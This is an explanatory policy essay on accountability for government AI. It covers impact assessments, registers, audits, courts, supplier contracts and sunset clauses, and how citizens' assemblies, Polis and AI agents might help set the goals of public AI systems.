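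Article 27 of the EU AI Act, which requires some users of high-risk AI to assess its effects on fundamental rights, exempts critical infrastructure. A city must assess software that checks who is eligible for a screening appointment, but not a safety system that controls its water supply. The water system's provider must still manage safety risks, test accuracy and design for human oversight. Those duties may prevent many accidents, but they don't require anyone to ask which neighbourhood is harmed when the software works as intended. For example, a dam program could pass every technical test even if it protects stored water by letting homes flood.

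Since 2020, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required federal departments to assess systems that make or support decisions about people's rights, benefits or interests. It includes systems that follow fixed rules, so it would cover software like Robodebt's. It exempts national security systems and doesn't bind provinces. It also doesn't cover flood forecasts, because predicting a river's level isn't a decision about a client.

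The department fills in a questionnaire, which produces an impact level from I to IV. At levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision. A score above 50% of the maximum means at least level III, but a department that earns 80% of the available points for precautions has its score reduced by 15%. A system that scores 55% can therefore drop to level II and no longer need a human to make the final decision. The reduction rewards precautions, but the department answers the questions itself and may want the lower level.

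Canadian departments must publish the results of their AI assessments. By late 2025 the country's new public register listed more than 400 federal AI systems, but departments had published only a few dozen assessments. Many of those systems make no decisions about people, so the gap doesn't show widespread disobedience. But an outsider would struggle to tell which departments had a valid exemption and which had ignored the rule.

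In April 2025, the White House budget office issued rules for how US federal agencies use AI. The rules define AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must presume that AI used in the safety-critical functions of dams, power grids, water systems and traffic control is high-impact. The rules cover dams more clearly than the EU list does. Agencies had a year to introduce testing before use, impact assessments, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal.

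The exceptions are broad. The rules exempt national security systems and some pilot programs, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would seriously impede the agency's work. An agency might also avoid the rules by claiming that its software merely informs a decision. And the rules don't bind cities or states, which run most of the country's water systems.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires countries to assess risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council members. It excludes national defence, lets countries exempt national security activities, and gives them some choice over how to deal with private companies. Countries report to one another on what they have done, but no special court can punish a country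 that does nothing.

### Challenging a decision

The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a listed high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously affects them. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Infrastructure systems are exempt from this requirement too. If a city cuts off somebody's water because of a safety system's output, the Act doesn't entitle that person to an explanation, although other laws may.

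Removing the exemption would help only partly, because the right belongs to a person who is the subject of a decision. It fits a patient refused treatment much better than a resident whose street floods after a hundred small adjustments to a floodgate. Anyone who suspects a breach, including one involving infrastructure, can complain to a market surveillance authority, which may be more useful for flood victims.

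An ombudsman can connect complaints that look unrelated. In New South Wales, people complained that the state's debt collector had emptied their bank accounts to recover unpaid fines. The state Ombudsman found that software had been issuing the orders to banks automatically. He obtained legal advice that this had been unlawful because the legislation gave the decision to a person. By the time he reported to parliament in 2021, the agency had changed its process, partly in response to his inquiries. But an ombudsman usually can't order a change, and the failed investigation of Robodebt shows how much an ombudsman depends on honest answers from officials.

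A change in the Omnibus could slow such work. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality watchdogs, must now request documents created under the AI Act from the market surveillance authority, which obtains them from the company or agency if necessary. These bodies can still ask the company or agency directly where other laws give them that power.

### Auditing afterwards

An auditor needs records from before anyone knew there was a problem. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log their operation, and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, though they may have none to keep if the supplier holds them. Six months may be enough for a traffic signal, but an error in a drought model could take several years to appear.

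Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended text, lists as serious incidents deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breaches of fundamental rights; and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A six-hour blackout that injured nobody might not qualify because power was restored, even though such near misses are often the best warning an auditor will get.

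The Omnibus made it easier to audit AI systems for bias. To look for racial bias in a health algorithm, an auditor has to know patients' ethnicity, which European privacy law strictly protects. The amendment doesn't require such checks, but it lets both providers and deployers use this data to find and correct harmful bias when no other data would work, under conditions that include deleting it afterwards.

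National audit offices can examine government AI without a complaint or an AI law. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by the Dutch government and found that only three met all its basic requirements. In 2023 the US Government Accountability Office compared agencies' inventories of AI uses with the instructions for compiling them and found incomplete or inaccurate entries at 15 of 20 agencies. Both offices could insist on seeing internal records, so they didn't have to rely on published statements. They could recommend changes, but ministers or agency heads decided whether to make them.

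### Stopping a system

Under the AI Act, a market surveillance authority can order a provider or deployer to correct a dangerous or unlawful system, and can have it withdrawn. These powers cover infrastructure, even where exemptions remove public information and individual rights. Companies face large fines, but each country decides how far its own public authorities can be fined. A fine on a city might punish taxpayers more than officials, so withdrawal is probably the more useful threat.

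Under the American rules, agencies must stop using high-impact AI that doesn't meet the minimum requirements, which is a strong sanction in principle, but each agency mostly judges its own compliance. The US regime for medical devices is better designed. Rost points out that the regulator, which has authorised more than 1,250 devices that contain AI, can require new labels or withdraw permission to sell a device. Its staff are separate from the companies they regulate, whereas an agency's chief AI officer works for the agency.

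Courts can stop a system that an agency wants to keep. The Dutch government used a program called SyRI to combine records from several agencies and flag people who might be committing welfare or tax fraud. Privacy groups and a trade union sued, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because the government had disclosed too little for anyone to check how the program worked. The government stopped using SyRI and did not appeal.

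The court didn't need proof that SyRI had wronged a particular person, and organisations could sue on behalf of people who might not know the program had flagged them. A similar right would help where flood models or outbreak alerts harm people who never receive a decision. American courts can also strike down a badly reasoned regulation, including one drafted with AI, but only if someone with legal standing and enough money sues.

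### Contracts with suppliers

Many public bodies buy their AI, so their contracts can matter as much as the law. In *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes*, a commentary for the libertarian Reason Foundation, Sill (2026) calls for enforceable accountability for both the AI that agencies buy and the AI they build. Suppliers have little reason to accept new obligations after a contract is signed, so agencies have to secure them beforehand.

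An audit right should let the agency test the software on its own cases and send in an independent expert. It should also cover subcontractors, because the supplier may have built its product on another company's model. Since the Omnibus, the AI Act has allowed fines when the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers fail to agree in writing on the information and access that the provider needs to comply. That agreement protects the provider, so a city that wants the same access has to negotiate for it.

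Access to logs should cover the inputs, the output, the version of the model and what the official did next. The agency should keep its own copy, in a format it can read, for as long as somebody could sue.

Suppliers should give agencies notice of changes early enough for a new test. Suppose a reservoir program gives advice every hour, or 8,760 times a year, and the supplier reports that an update leaves 99% of the advice unchanged. The update still changes about 88 pieces of advice a year. If the reservoir has 150 hours of storms a year and all the changes fall in those hours, more than half of the advice given during storms, when it matters most, will be different. The agency should therefore test the update on past storms and keep the old version until it is satisfied. American medical-device rules are a useful model. Rost describes plans in which a maker sets out in advance how a device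 may change after approval.

The agency also needs to be able to afford to change suppliers. Suppose a city pays its supplier 1 million a year and a rival offers the same service for 0.8 million. Switching would save the city 1 million over five years, before the cost of moving. If moving its data and retraining staff costs 1.5 million, the city will stay, and the supplier knows this. If the contract guarantees usable data, documentation and six months of help, and this cuts the cost of moving to 0.6 million, the city can switch and still save 0.4 million. It may also get a lower price from its current supplier by threatening to leave.

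Usually only the city can enforce these terms. Officials embarrassed by a bad purchase may prefer not to use their audit rights. Publishing the terms and the audit results would make it harder for them to skip audits.

### Expiry dates for emergency systems

A sunset clause ends a system's legal authority on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. The agency must therefore win a majority to keep the system, rather than critics having to win one to stop it.

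Australia's COVIDSafe, a contact-tracing app that did not use AI, had no fixed end date. The 2020 law strictly limited the use of its data and required the data to be deleted at the end, but let the health minister decide when the app was no longer needed. It ran until August 2022. The government then said the app had found only two infected people whom manual tracing had missed. A vote after six months might have ended it much sooner.

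A 2023 French law for the Paris Olympics allowed AI to scan video for events such as crowd surges until 31 March 2025, and required an evaluation. The evaluators found that the software worked reasonably well for some tasks and poorly for others. Parliament tried to extend the trial in a bill on transport security, but the Constitutional Council struck out the extension because it had too little to do with the original bill. Supporters then proposed the extension again in a bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics. The expiry date meant they had to ask for more time, but it didn't ensure that legislators would debate the evidence separately from the rest of a bill.

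A sunset clause for drought or outbreak software should require a published evaluation and a separate vote before renewal, and should end the system's access to data when its authority expires. The agency must also stay able to work without the software. If it has dismissed the staff who used to allocate water by hand, legislators will have little choice but to renew. For the same reason, the expiry date should fall outside the flood or flu season.

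### Where consequences are missing

By Bovens's three conditions for accountability, the instruments do best on explanation. They are much weaker on consequences, especially for public bodies.

| Instrument | Explanation | Questioning | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most listed uses | Register, impact assessment, reasons for the person affected | Market surveillance authority | Correction, withdrawal or fines, though countries may spare public bodies from fines |
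| EU AI Act, infrastructure | National register and incident reports, with no public entry | Market surveillance authority | The same |
| Canada's directive | Published assessment, reasons for the person affected | Mostly within government | Internal discipline, no outside penalty |
| US federal rules | Inventory of uses | Agency's AI officer and the White House budget office | Agency must stop using the system, but largely judges itself |
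| UK standard and Dutch register | Public record, often absent | Only if another body takes an interest | None of their own |
| Australian statements | General statement, absent at 72 of 173 bodies | Only if another body takes an interest | None of their own |
| Council of Europe convention | Countries' reports | Other member countries | No fines or special court |
| Audit offices and ombudsmen | Access to internal records | Strong | Recommendations and publicity |
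| Legislative committees | Evidence and hearings | Strong | Political pressure |
| Courts | Evidence in a lawsuit | Strong | Can end a system, if somebody sues |
| Supplier contracts | Logs, tests and notice of changes | The agency that bought the system | Damages or termination, which residents usually can't enforce |
| Sunset clauses | Agency's case for renewal | Legislature | Authority ends unless legislators renew it |

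## How can the public help set the goals?

A law can make a water agency test its drought software and keep the logs, but someone still has to set the software's goals, usually an official or a supplier. Governments have experimented with giving the public more say, mostly on climate policy and technology law. Ordinary people have often produced workable proposals, but getting governments to act on them has been harder.

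### Four decisions

For example, residents could help decide whether to build an AI system that shares out their region's water during a drought, what its goals should be, how to weigh competing harms, and when to switch it off.

| Decision | Most suitable method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to build it | Legislature, or an election if parties disagree about it | Voters choose a whole programme at once |
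| What it should aim at | Online consultation for ideas, then the legislature | People who respond aren't typical |
| How to weigh competing harms | Citizens' assembly | Only a few people take part |
| When to switch it off | Legislature, under conditions set in advance | Members may put off the vote |

An election gives everyone an equal vote, but each vote covers taxes, hospitals and everything else, so a winning candidate can't claim that voters approved a particular setting in a program. A legislature controls the budget and can write an expiry date into law. Anyone can contribute to an online consultation, including a farmer who knows that a well has run dry.

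A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, chosen partly by lot, who hear evidence, discuss it and vote on recommendations. It suits questions such as how much stored water to give up to prevent a home from flooding, because members have time to learn how the number affects decisions.

The assembly's members will still disagree about the number, so it needs a way to combine their answers. Suppose five members say how many false flood alarms they would accept for each flood caught, and their answers are 2, 3, 4, 6 and 50. The average is 13, mostly because of the member who said 50. If she raises her answer to 500, the average jumps to 103, but the median stays at 4. Using the median therefore gives members little reason to exaggerate.

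### The French and British climate assemblies

France's Citizens' Convention for Climate grew out of the Yellow Vest protests of 2018, which began partly over a planned rise in the carbon tax. The government asked 150 people to find fair ways to cut emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030. Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues (2022) watched the proceedings and surveyed the members for *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy*. The organisers generated 300,000 random phone numbers, reached 11,400 people and picked 190 willing candidates to match the population by age, gender, education, region and job. They set no quota for opinions on climate change, and the members were more concerned about the environment than the French public.

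The British organisers tried to avoid this. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*, they sent four-fifths of their invitations to random addresses and the rest to the most deprived areas. They then chose 108 people who together matched the country's demographics and its level of concern about climate change. Both assemblies still left out anyone unwilling to give up several weekends.

The French members worked for nine months, at a total cost of €6.7 million, and approved 149 measures. These included compulsory building renovation, new taxes and a lower speed limit on motorways. The members voted down a plan to cut the working week from 35 hours to 28, which many considered unrealistic.

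President Macron had promised to pass the French climate convention's proposals on "without filter". After the final vote he accepted 146 and refused three: the speed limit, a 4% tax on dividends and a change to the constitution's preamble. The government then rewrote many of the accepted proposals. An early count, in *What went wrong with the French climate convention*, found that the government had accepted 10% unchanged, modified or weakened 37% and rejected 53%. *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) found that 20% had been implemented and another 51% implemented in modified form. Later decisions may explain part of the difference, and analysts can also disagree about when a weakened proposal still counts as implemented.

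Both counts give a minor labelling rule the same weight as a major renovation programme. The government estimated that its climate bill would deliver only half to two-thirds of the emissions target, and France's High Council on Climate thought the figure was lower. When the members met again to grade the government's response, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10, though Giraudet and colleagues suspect that some voted zero as a protest.

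Six parliamentary committees commissioned Britain's climate assembly, which made more than fifty recommendations in September 2020 (Carnegie Endowment, 2020). They covered travel, home heating, food and electricity. In *Climate Assembly UK* (2021), a summary of its inquiry, a House of Commons committee complained that ministers had promised a point-by-point reply and then dropped the idea. The government again declined to give one in September 2021, according to *Government responds to BEIS Committee’s Climate Assembly report*.

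The business department told MPs that it was using the findings as evidence for its climate strategies, and that many of the recommendations were in line with existing policy. But policies the government already had are poor evidence of the assembly's influence. edie's *UK Government ‘not taking the public’s views on net-zero transition into account’* reports that the committee also found policies that went against the recommendations, such as a proposed cut in air passenger duty. Without a full reply, a member who had given up six weekends couldn't find out why ministers had rejected her idea. Involve, the charity that ran the assembly, found that members' belief that they had a say in what Parliament does rose during the meetings, then fell almost to where it had started.

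These cases seem typical. CAST's *Using citizens' assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025), a British review of the research, concludes that national climate assemblies have had limited influence on policy, and warns that organisers can steer an assembly by choosing its question. For example, a water agency that asks an assembly how its software should share out water has already decided to use the software. The French members had some freedom over what they discussed, and refused to take up the carbon tax.

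A deeper objection is that nobody elected the members. Giraudet and colleagues found that the convention failed to win much support among the public, and its members voted against putting most of the eligible measures to a referendum. Ireland has held three referendums after its assemblies, and voters agreed with the assembly in two. A referendum on every setting in a water program would be absurd, but a legislature could vote on an assembly's main recommendations.

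### Finding agreement with Polis

An assembly has room for perhaps 150 people, while Polis, a free program released in 2012, can handle thousands. Participants read short statements written by other participants and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can add their own statements but can't reply to anyone directly, so they have little opportunity to insult each other.

The software puts the votes in a table, with a row for each person and a column for each statement, and groups people who voted alike. It can then look for statements that every group accepts. One way to score a statement is to multiply together the share of each group that agrees with it:

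$$\text{score} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_k$$

where *p* is the share of a group that agrees and *k* is the number of groups. With 900 people in one group and 100 in another, a statement that 90% of the first group and 10% of the second support has 82% support overall but a score of only 0.09. A statement that 70% of each group support has less support overall, but its score is 0.49. The small group therefore can't be outvoted simply because it is small.

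In Taiwan's best-known use of Polis, a 2015 project called vTaiwan asked people how the country should regulate Uber. Volunteer programmers ran the project with government support. Supporters and opponents of Uber formed separate groups, but both groups agreed on some points, including that drivers should carry passenger insurance. The government drew on these points when it wrote rules that let app-based taxis operate legally.

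vTaiwan claims that 80% of the 26 technology issues it has discussed led to government action. That is its own figure, and "action" can mean many things. Officials may also have been readier to discuss issues on which they already meant to act.

Polis is better at finding shared aims than at settling trade-offs. In 2025 the Kentucky county that includes Bowling Green used it to help write a 25-year plan, and 2,370 of the 3,940 ideas each had the agreement of over 80% of respondents. People can agree on better roads and a cleaner river without deciding which to pay for first. In a drought, they may all accept that hospitals should get water first and still disagree about whether farms or factories should come next.

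### AI as a mediator

AI can also help people write a statement together. In experiments published in 2024, Tessler and colleagues tested an early example, Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", with small groups. Members wrote down their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted several group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The members criticised the winning draft, and the AI revised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

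That advantage is modest, and people can prefer a statement's wording without accepting a policy. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) cites another experiment, in which AI suggestions made political conversations feel better without changing anyone's views on policy. It also reports that the city government of Washington, D.C. adopted an AI-assisted discussion platform in 2025, but this alone doesn't show that the platform improved the city's decisions.

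### Sending an agent instead

The Habermas Machine still needs people to take part in the discussion. Anthis and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, propose letting AI agents do this for them. An agent interviews a person about an issue, then argues for that person's views against other people's agents. After each contribution, another AI revises a draft policy.

The researchers first tried this with invented characters instead of real people. The agents agreed at the earliest possible moment in all 1,000 discussions, because the characters were easily satisfied with general statements. The researchers therefore changed the task to dividing a budget among four priorities, so that more money for one meant less for another.

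In a further 5,947 simulated discussions, the researchers varied the agents' instructions and measured how close the final budget came to what each character wanted. Characters had more influence if their agents wrote longer messages, cooperated less or stated their preferences as numbers. Agents that spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 also did better, while those that ran on Mistral Large did worse than the rest.

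In a real consultation, this would give some people more say because they had chosen a better model or told their agent to be stubborn. An organiser could give everyone the same model and word limit, but their instructions would still differ. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent may speak, but have not tested how well this works.

They then recruited 746 Americans, who tried three methods in random order. On a ten-point scale, participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 for joining a discussion themselves, 6.9 for sending an agent, and 6.1 for giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. Most said their agent had represented them accurately, but one participant felt "steamrolled" and another complained of having "no agency in the discussion".

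The paper's summary reports that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion. The 68% figure comes from one questionnaire. The same calculation gives about 58% using participants' direct comparisons of the three methods, and 40% using their ratings during the discussions.

Even in "direct discussion", participants talked to four AI agents rather than to other people, so the trial can't show that agents come close to a real citizens' assembly. When asked to imagine a discussion with humans, participants split evenly over whether they would prefer it to sending an agent. Participants changed their own budgets slightly more when they took part themselves (15.4 percentage points) than when they sent an agent (13.9), which suggests that people lose something by staying away.

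### Can a simulated citizen consent?

An agent that speaks for a real person resembles a lawyer, because the person can choose it, read what it said and dismiss it. An invented character speaks for nobody. A city could create 10,000 simulated residents in an afternoon and announce that 72% of them accept the new water rules, even though no real resident had agreed to them.

Consent matters because the people who bear the losses should have some say in accepting them, and a simulated farmer has no crops to lose. Even if a model correctly predicted that a real farmer would agree, she might want to set conditions first, or change her mind after hearing from her neighbours. Unlike a simulated farmer, who exists only while the program runs, she can also hold officials to account by asking in two years why her allocation fell, complaining to an ombudsman or voting against the council.

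The accuracy of simulated residents is also doubtful. Anthis and colleagues cite research in which agents with assigned political positions drifted towards the model's leanings during a debate. Ten thousand simulated residents might therefore mostly reflect the leanings of one model.

Simulations can still be useful before a consultation, for example to find a confusing question or an overlooked objection. Anthis and colleagues also make a reasonable case for using agents to represent real people in discussions that would otherwise exclude the public, such as those involving confidential information. They recommend using agents to amplify human input rather than replace it.

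### Ten thousand letters by lunchtime

Organised campaigns already dominate some consultations, such as the British water review whose responses the Consult tool sorted. Officials can group campaign letters because they tend to look alike, but a language model can write thousands that all look different. If 1,000 residents respond to a plan and 60% oppose it, one person who adds 4,000 fake letters of support can cut the apparent opposition to 12%.

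Britain already has an AI tool for objecting to planning applications, as the researcher Chris Schmitz points out in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). His remedy is to let each citizen respond once. To enforce that, an agency has to check identities so that it knows who has already responded. But a tenant may not want to criticise her landlord under her own name, and a list of who objected to what would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

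A public consultation can accept only one response per resident while partly protecting anonymity. One office checks that a person is a resident and issues a single-use code, using cryptography that prevents the office from later linking the code to that person. The agency running the consultation accepts one response per code and doesn't receive the person's name. People without identity documents would need another way to take part, and a response that describes an unusual house may still reveal who sent it.

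The code can't show that a resident wrote her own letter, and perhaps it shouldn't have to, because someone who struggles with written English may use AI to make a genuine objection. A false letter also does less damage if officials look for new arguments instead of counting supporters. When they need to know how many people support a plan, they can survey a random sample of residents. Extra letters don't affect a survey or a citizens' assembly, because the organisers decide whom to invite.

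### A duty to answer

The effect of all these methods depends on what the authority does with the result. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) ranks public processes by how much power they hold, starting from none. At the next level, the public only informs the authority, which can do as it likes. At the level after that, the authority must carry out the public's decision unless it amends or vetoes that decision by a procedure fixed in advance. Above that, the decision is binding.

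Macron's promise sounded like one of the higher levels, but the convention had no agreed rule for vetoes, so in practice it only advised him. More power isn't always better, and Ovadya and colleagues warn against binding an authority to the result of a process whose participants were badly informed or unrepresentative. Alan Renwick, a political scientist who submitted evidence to MPs, argued that an assembly should assist government and Parliament, not replace them, but that the government should reply to each recommendation.

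Scottish law required ministers to respond to the report of Scotland's Climate Assembly, though they could reject any of its proposals. According to the Scottish Government's *Scotland's Climate Assembly*, ministers had six months to state how they would respond. They published their response in December 2021, and the assembly's members met again two months later to discuss it.

A government's duty to answer an assembly also needs someone who can enforce it. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agency's duty from a right that an affected person can use. North Carolina, for example, tells its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but the same document gives those people no enforceable right to be notified. The duty to answer an assembly could fail in the same way if only the government can complain about a missing reply.

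For the drought software, a council could adopt a rule giving itself three months to accept the assembly's weights or publish its reasons for changing them. If it did neither, any resident could go to court. The rule could also put the assembly's weights into effect automatically after the deadline, so that councillors who wanted different weights would have to vote for them in public.
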